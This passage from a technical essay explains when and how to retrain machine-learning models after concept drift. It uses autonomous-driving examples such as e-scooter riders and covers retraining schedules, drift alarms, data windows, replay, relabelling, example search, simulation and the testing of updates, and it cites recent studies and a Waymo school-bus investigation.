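
With C = $50,000 and a = $100, the best interval is √1,000, or about 32 days.

| Days between retrainings | Retraining, per day | Staleness, per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $7,143 | $350 | $7,493 |
| 16 | $3,125 | $800 | $3,925 |
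| 32 | $1,563 | $1,600 | $3,163 |
| 64 | $781 | $3,200 | $3,981 |
| 180 | $278 | $9,000 | $9,278 |

A team can use the formula with rough estimates of a and C. An interval twice or half as long as the best one costs only about 25% more, and because of the square root, a team would have to misjudge a or C by a factor of four to be that far off. It is harder to express a in dollars, because someone has to put a price on a wrong forecast.

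The formula also assumes that retraining removes the whole staleness cost. If a motion predictor does not distinguish e-scooter riders from pedestrians, then even after retraining it will predict a speed between the two that is wrong for both. Its developers would pay C every month and gain very little.

### Why the formula fails for a sudden change

Now suppose the correct answers stay the same for months and then change overnight, as they did when Germany legalised e-scooters. The staleness cost is zero before the change and $30,000 a day from then until the team retrains. If such a change happens once every 300 days on average, the expected daily cost grows by 30,000/300 = $100 each day, and the formula again gives 32 days.

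On that schedule, the team retrains nine or ten times for every change, and only one of those retrainings is useful. The outdated model stays in use for an average of 16 days after the change. Each change costs about $950,000, half for retraining and half from using the outdated model. A team that noticed the change and replaced the model within two days would pay $110,000.

Two days may not yield enough new data, however. A scheduled retraining has the same problem if it falls on the day after the change, because nearly all the available examples will predate the change. A model retrained too early may learn noise, while a long wait keeps the outdated model in use. *When to Retrain after Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) proposes a way to decide how long to wait. Its method, CALIPER, starts after an alarm and predicts each new measurement from earlier moments that resembled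 the present one. If giving the closest matches more weight improves the predictions, and there are enough close matches, the new data probably contain a pattern that a model can learn, and retraining begins.

CALIPER needs no labels and no trial retraining. On four collections of time series, with three kinds of model, it matched or beat retraining on the best fixed amount of new data. It assumes that the next measurement depends on the present one, an assumption that fits the recorded paths of road users much better than it fits single photographs.

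*Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* (2025) treats sudden changes as a budgeting problem, in which training is spread over time to minimize average error. It assumes that the lengths of the stable periods between changes all come from the same probability distribution. Such a distribution is hard to estimate for city traffic, because the arrival of rental scooters in 2017, the German regulation of 2019 and the Paris ban of 2023 are too few and too different from one another.

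### Schedules against alarms

The example above favours alarms because it assumes fast detection and no false alarms. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the policies under conditions less favourable to alarms, in 3,933 runs with artificial data, network traffic and loan records. Each policy could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times, and each new model took some time to train and install. The table gives the average accuracy on the artificial data after the change, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

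| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Alarm when errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Alarm from ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a schedule worked best after sudden and gradual changes. The error-threshold policy reacted to noise and used between 66% and 77% of its allotted retrainings before anything had changed. The ADWIN policy retrained too rarely, using only 30% of its allotted retrainings during gradual changes. Alarm-based retraining did better than the schedule when conditions kept switching back and forth, but that difference could be due to chance.

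The test favored retraining on a schedule over retraining after an alarm. The change always came halfway through the data, when about half of the scheduled retrainings were still to come. Retraining was also strictly limited, so every false alarm used up one of the few retrainings allowed. On the other hand, the correct answers arrived immediately, and a delay would have hurt the alarm policies further.

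Dasari also tried ADWIN on card-fraud data, in which 3.5% of transactions were fraudulent. ADWIN used up all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings. Scooter riders are similarly rare on many streets, so a team should test an alarm on its own past data before letting it trigger an expensive retraining.

Delays can also make retraining less frequent than planned. When a new model took 520 time steps to train and install, a plan to retrain every 500 steps produced a new model only about every 1,000, because no retraining could start while another was under way. A company that plans to retrain monthly but needs five weeks for training and safety tests would have the same problem.

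### The price of retraining

An ordinary drift alarm does not account for the cost of retraining. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, propose a method that does. It forecasts the accuracy of the current model and its possible replacements from how a few past models performed, then compares the predicted costs of retraining and of waiting, allowing for uncertainty.

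On electricity-price data, the usual version of ADWIN led to one retraining on average, whether retraining was cheap or expensive. In hindsight, the best number was 5.6 when retraining was cheap and zero when it was expensive. The new method retrained 2.5 and 0.1 times, respectively. It had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets, but its lead over the next-best method ranged from 18% on wildlife photographs to less than 0.1% on restaurant reviews.

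Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile over H periods:

number of retrainings ≤ H − √(α/L)

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong, and L is the largest difference in error rate between models from successive periods. Over 12 months, with α = 2 and L = 0.01, the square root is about 14. The limit is then below zero, so the team should keep its current model.

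In retail forecasting, a team can save computing time by retraining less often when conditions are stable. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten models on two collections of sales data. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75% and hardly changed the accuracy of the sales forecasts. Even without any retraining for a year, accuracy fell by less than 5% with most models. Forecasts of the range within which sales would fall lost slightly more accuracy, up to 5 or 6%. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) adds that less frequent retraining did not make successive forecasts less consistent with one another.

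Zanotti points out that demand in both datasets had no marked trends or concept shift. This means *a* in the interval formula was close to zero, so a long interval was bound to do well. The result is a good reason to measure *a* before setting a schedule, but it does not support yearly retraining for a motion predictor in a city where scooters have just arrived.

Retraining a model only when a monitor raises an alarm can save energy if the monitor works well. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) maintained models that predict failures of disks and computing jobs, using monitors that compare old and new inputs. With the best monitor for each of three datasets, retraining on an alarm used 6% to 44% less energy than retraining on a schedule, without a loss of accuracy. But the team identified the best monitors from the results. Another monitor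 never raised an alarm on a dataset where retraining would have improved the model's score by at least 4%. Two others raised so many alarms on another dataset that retraining used more energy than it did on a schedule.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a policy with more options. If the evidence for a change is strong but labels are scarce, it alerts staff and keeps the current model. If a new model does badly, it restores the old one. The researchers expected this policy to do at least as well as simpler ones everywhere, but report that it did not. When retraining costs were low, frequent retraining worked best. On four of 13 data streams, the new policy did better than retraining on a schedule, retraining after an alarm and never retraining, but only within a limited range of retraining costs.

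These studies support frequent retraining where it takes few resources and conditions change, and retraining on a schedule where false alarms are likely. An alarm is most useful as an addition to a schedule, for large changes that need a response before the next scheduled retraining.

### Continuous updating

When Dasari let the models trained on artificial data learn from every new example, their accuracy after the change was about 77% under every retraining policy, including never retraining. The models were linear and received each correct answer immediately. A motion predictor also gets its labels within seconds, so a company could try the same approach in a car.

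A model that changes after every encounter is hard to test, because it is never quite the model that engineers approved. A burst of faulty sensor data could also make it worse within minutes. Fleet operators can instead collect examples continuously and release updates in steps. In 2023 Waymo described regular software releases, each tested before it went to the whole fleet. After very heavy fog caused trouble in San Francisco, its engineers ran a newer version on the same scene, and it handled the fog.

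### Recent data or all data

Developers can retrain on the whole archive or only on a recent window. Suppose a predictor needs the average speed of scooter riders, and a small test fleet records five riders a day. Individual speeds have a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s, and the average rises by 0.002 m/s every day as companies introduce faster scooters. An average over the last W days describes conditions about W/2 days ago, so it is too low by 0.001W. Its expected squared error is

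1.5²/(5W) + (0.001W)²

The first term comes from having few examples and the second from their age. The best window is about 61 days, with a typical error of 0.11 m/s. The error rises to 0.21 m/s with a window of 10 days and to 0.37 m/s with a window of a year.

With 500 riders a day instead of five, the best window is 13 days. Rare road users therefore need a longer window than common ones, so any single cut-off date is a compromise. A team can instead drop most of its old pedestrian recordings and keep all those of scooter riders.

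Experiments show the same trade-off. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compares windows of 100 to 2,000 examples. After a change, the model with the smallest window adapted faster than the one with the largest, but ended up less accurate. The paper's system therefore combines models with windows of different sizes.

Discarding old data can have little effect on accuracy. In a study by Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues, scheduled retraining on a recent window used almost 25% less energy than retraining on the full history. The window gave the same accuracy on one dataset and slightly better accuracy on another. On the third, which covered only 29 days, the full history gave up to 1.5% better accuracy, perhaps because the dataset was too small to discard any of it.

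### Forgetting and replay

A window of recent data can also leave out conditions that will return. The review *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) warns that moving windows may discard data that are still useful. A detector retrained only on recordings from June to August may get worse at recognising people in snow, even though snowy conditions have not changed. This forgetting can be severe, as it was when Lamaakal and colleagues retrained a whole model on newly labelled images.

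Replay is a common countermeasure. Developers mix stored examples into the new training data, and if r is the share of old ones, training minimises

(1 − r) × error on new examples + r × error on old examples

With r = 0.3, each batch of 100 examples contains 70 new ones and 30 old ones. A random selection from the archive would consist mostly of ordinary daytime traffic, which the new data already cover. It makes more sense to store examples of snow, night scenes, wheelchair users and anything else the latest recordings lack.

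Reweighting keeps the whole archive but makes some examples count less. If a team halves an example's weight every six months, a two-year-old recording counts one-sixteenth as much as a new one. This weight depends only on age, so a rare snow scene loses weight as fast as a redundant picture of an empty street. A team can avoid this by weighting scenes according to how often each kind now occurs, as long as the archive contains enough examples of each kind.

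In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) used photographs and texts labelled by date to compare two methods for reducing forgetting with ordinary training on all the data collected so far. A-GEM uses stored examples to prevent updates that would increase the error on old data, while EWC resists changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier data. Neither was consistently more accurate than ordinary training on later data. These results don't count against using replay for its intended purpose, preserving accuracy on old cases, but nobody should expect it to prepare a model for new ones.

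### When old data have become wrong

Replay and reweighting assume that the old labels are still correct. If developers retrain the German enforcement-camera software with r = 0.3 and the stored scooter photographs are still labelled "not permitted", the model cannot distinguish old photographs from new ones, so it learns to assign a scooter a 30% probability of being "not permitted". If more than half of the scooter photographs were old, it would still classify scooters as "not permitted".

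The right treatment of an old example depends on what has changed.

| Change | State of the old data | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Paris removes its rental scooters | Correct, but with more riders than the street now has | Keep, with less weight |
| Germany legalises e-scooters | Correct images, wrong labels | Relabel under the new rule |
| Pedestrians learn that driverless taxis always brake | Accurate record of behaviour that has changed | Replace scenes at the kerb with new ones |
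| Developers add the category "scooter rider" | Some "person" labels are now too coarse | Find the riders and relabel them |

Annotators can revise a label that follows from a rule, but not one that records what somebody did. If a recording from 2018 shows a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, no annotator can tell whether the same person would wait today. Developers have to collect new recordings of pedestrians at the kerb, but they can keep old ones of people walking along the pavement.

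### Adding a category to an old archive

A detector cannot learn the category "scooter rider" while many scooter riders in its training archive are labelled "person". Training raises the score of the labelled category and lowers the scores of the others, so each of these old examples trains the model not to predict "scooter rider".

Suppose a team adds 5,000 riders newly labelled "scooter rider" to an archive in which another 1,000 are labelled "person". For a typical rider, training then pushes the model towards a probability of 83% for "scooter rider" and 17% for "person". The problem is worse if the old labels are concentrated in one kind of image. For example, if most of the distant riders are in the old part of the archive, the model may continue to label distant riders as "person".

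The team first has to define the new category, as MicroVision did, including whether it covers someone pushing a scooter. Annotators can then recheck the archive, using software to narrow the search. Suppose the archive contains a million people, 2,000 of them riders. A preliminary classifier that flags 90% of riders and 1% of everyone else would leave about 11,800 people to check. It would miss 200 riders, probably the small or half-hidden ones, so annotators should also check a random sample of the people it didn't flag.

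The labels in test data need updating too. If 200 e-scooter riders in an old test set are still labelled "person", an improved detector that recognises all of them as riders will appear to make 200 mistakes.

### Finding the examples

Before annotators can label new riders, someone has to find them in the recordings. Waymo's *Seeing is Knowing* describes how the company did this in 2020, using scooter riders as an example. Engineers had previously filtered the driving logs by simple properties, such as a certain height and a speed of 0 to 20 mph. This found scooter riders, but also most pedestrians, joggers and slow cyclists.

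Waymo and Google Research replaced the filter with a tool called Content Search, which converts every object in the logs into an embedding and indexes the embeddings. When an engineer submits a picture of a scooter rider, the tool computes its embedding and within seconds returns the objects whose embeddings are closest. The picture can come from the logs or the internet, and it can even be a drawing. Engineers can also search for narrow categories or for words on signs and vehicles.

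This tool was useful because the logs covered 20 million miles and billions of objects, but Waymo doesn't say how many riders the tool found or missed. An index of detected objects also leaves out anyone the detector missed, and engineers have to know about a new vehicle before they can search for it.

Motional's *Technically Speaking* (2022) describes a way around both limitations. Motional, a robotaxi developer, reprocessed its recordings in a data centre with a more powerful system that did not have to work in real time. Software then compared the results with what the car had detected at the time. Objects that only the data-centre system had found went into a special training set, whatever their category. The comparison also revealed wrong forecasts, which helped when the company entered a new city. In Santa Monica, its cars met many pedestrians with surfboards, who had not appeared in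 its data from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh or Singapore. The method still misses anything that neither system detects.

Open-vocabulary models now let engineers search for an object by describing it in words, although they are still unreliable for small, rare things. Engineers can use a description or an example picture to find the first few e-scooter riders, then run a similarity search to find more. They can also compare the car's detections with those of a stronger system to find some of the riders the car missed.

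### Simulated scooter encounters

Some encounters are too rare or dangerous to collect. *Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving* uses about ten hours of recorded driving in Indianapolis, which included no collisions or near-collisions with e-scooters. The team rebuilt one encounter in a simulator and changed its timing, but not the recorded paths, so that the car and scooter would reach the same place at the same time.

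The simulated rider moves according to a social force model, in which one force pulls the rider towards a destination and another pushes the rider away from the car, more strongly as the car gets closer. The car drove at 5.6 m/s and the scooter at 4.0 to 4.8 m/s. In three versions the car kept its speed and hit the rider every time, even when the rider tried to avoid it. In two versions the car braked when the rider came too close in front of it, and it did not hit the rider.

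This shows that the braking rule works in one situation, and that the simulator can turn a harmless recording into a hard test. It cannot show how often such situations arise, because the team created the danger by choosing the timing. It also does not show how real riders act in the last second before a crash, because the recordings don't include that moment and the team assumed the avoidance force. The paper also describes its "aggressive" rider in two conflicting ways, once as ignoring the car and once as avoiding it more strongly.

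Simulated encounters are therefore more useful for testing than for training. A motion predictor trained on thousands of them would learn the force model, and would predict real riders' movements only as accurately as that model does.

### Predicting the next model without new data

If a model's parameters change steadily from one retraining to the next, developers could perhaps extend the trend and skip the new data. In the simplest version, a parameter that was 0.50 last year and is 0.56 now will be 0.62 next year. In general,

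θ_next = θ_now + α × (θ_now − θ_previous)

where θ stands for all the parameters and α sets how far to extend the trend.

Madaan and colleagues tested this on news texts, research abstracts, satellite images and yearbook portraits. They also tried averaging past models and shrinking all the parameters of the latest one. No method was consistently better than using the latest model. Extending the trend usually made things worse. The best α for summarising news, which the team found using future data, was often below 1 and sometimes negative, meaning that a step backwards would have been better. Shrinking the parameters helped with the news texts but not with most of the other data.

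An earlier method had reported more success, but according to Madaan and colleagues it used unlabelled data from the future period. They argue that without such data, or a well-founded assumption about how the world will change, the future can differ from the past in any way. For example, no one could have predicted e-scooter riders from the parameters of a detector trained each year up to 2016.

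### Testing an update

A new model should be tested separately on the old cases and on the new group, and should pass both tests, because a single average can hide a failure in either. Suppose an update cuts the forecasting error rate for scooter riders from 25% to 10% but raises it for everyone else from 5% to 5.4%. In 10,000 encounters, 2% of them with riders, the update prevents 30 errors and adds about 39. Whether that is an improvement depends on how dangerous the errors are, so the team should set error limits for each group before it sees the results.

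To find small losses on old cases, developers should run the old and new models on the same examples. If the new model corrects 60 errors in 10,000 cases and makes 100 new ones, the net increase of 40 errors is about three times its standard error of √160, or 12.6. If each model were tested on a separate sample of 10,000, the same increase of 0.4 percentage points would be only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

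The new group needs its own test cases, from scenes not used in training. A perfect score on a few riders proves little, because a model has to forecast 59 independent riders without an error to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its forecasts are wrong. Motional also runs updated models through simulated scenes chosen from past problems, such as sudden braking or a safety driver taking over, to check whether an improvement in one place has caused a failure elsewhere.

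Tests on stored cases cannot cover every situation on the road. Software companies therefore often give a new version to a small share of users first, which they call a canary release. Sadeghian and colleagues put every retrained model through two such stages and restored the old model if the new one failed. This protects against a model trained on corrupted data, such as images from a faulty camera.

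When one retraining was weighted the same as one wrong prediction, leaving out the protective canary stages improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 data streams, presumably because the stages delayed good models. But that calculation weights all errors equally, and a wrong forecast that leads to a collision does far more harm than most.

Rare faults also take time to find in a small release. To show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs less than once in 100,000 km, a company's vehicles must drive about 300,000 km without the fault occurring. Fifty vehicles that each drive 300 km a day would take 20 days. A thousand vehicles would take one day, but any fault would be in all of them.

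Waymo's attempts to stop its robotaxis from illegally passing school buses show why field checks have to continue after the full release. The company said it had completed a software update to fix the problem by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the fix had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passes during the 2025 school year.

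School buses had flashing lights and stop arms long before there were robotaxis, so this is not a case of a changed environment. The regulator has not reached a conclusion. Waymo or the regulator would have to compare illegal passes per school bus encounter before and after the update to find out whether it helped.

In one of the Austin incidents, the robotaxi stopped behind the bus, received assistance from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the stop arms were still out. A test of the driving software alone could have missed this failure, so field checks need to include the remote staff and the instructions they give. An update for scooter riders also needs field checks. Zoox installed its fix for the fallen-rider fault quickly, but the company can learn how well it works only from later encounters with people beside its vehicles.
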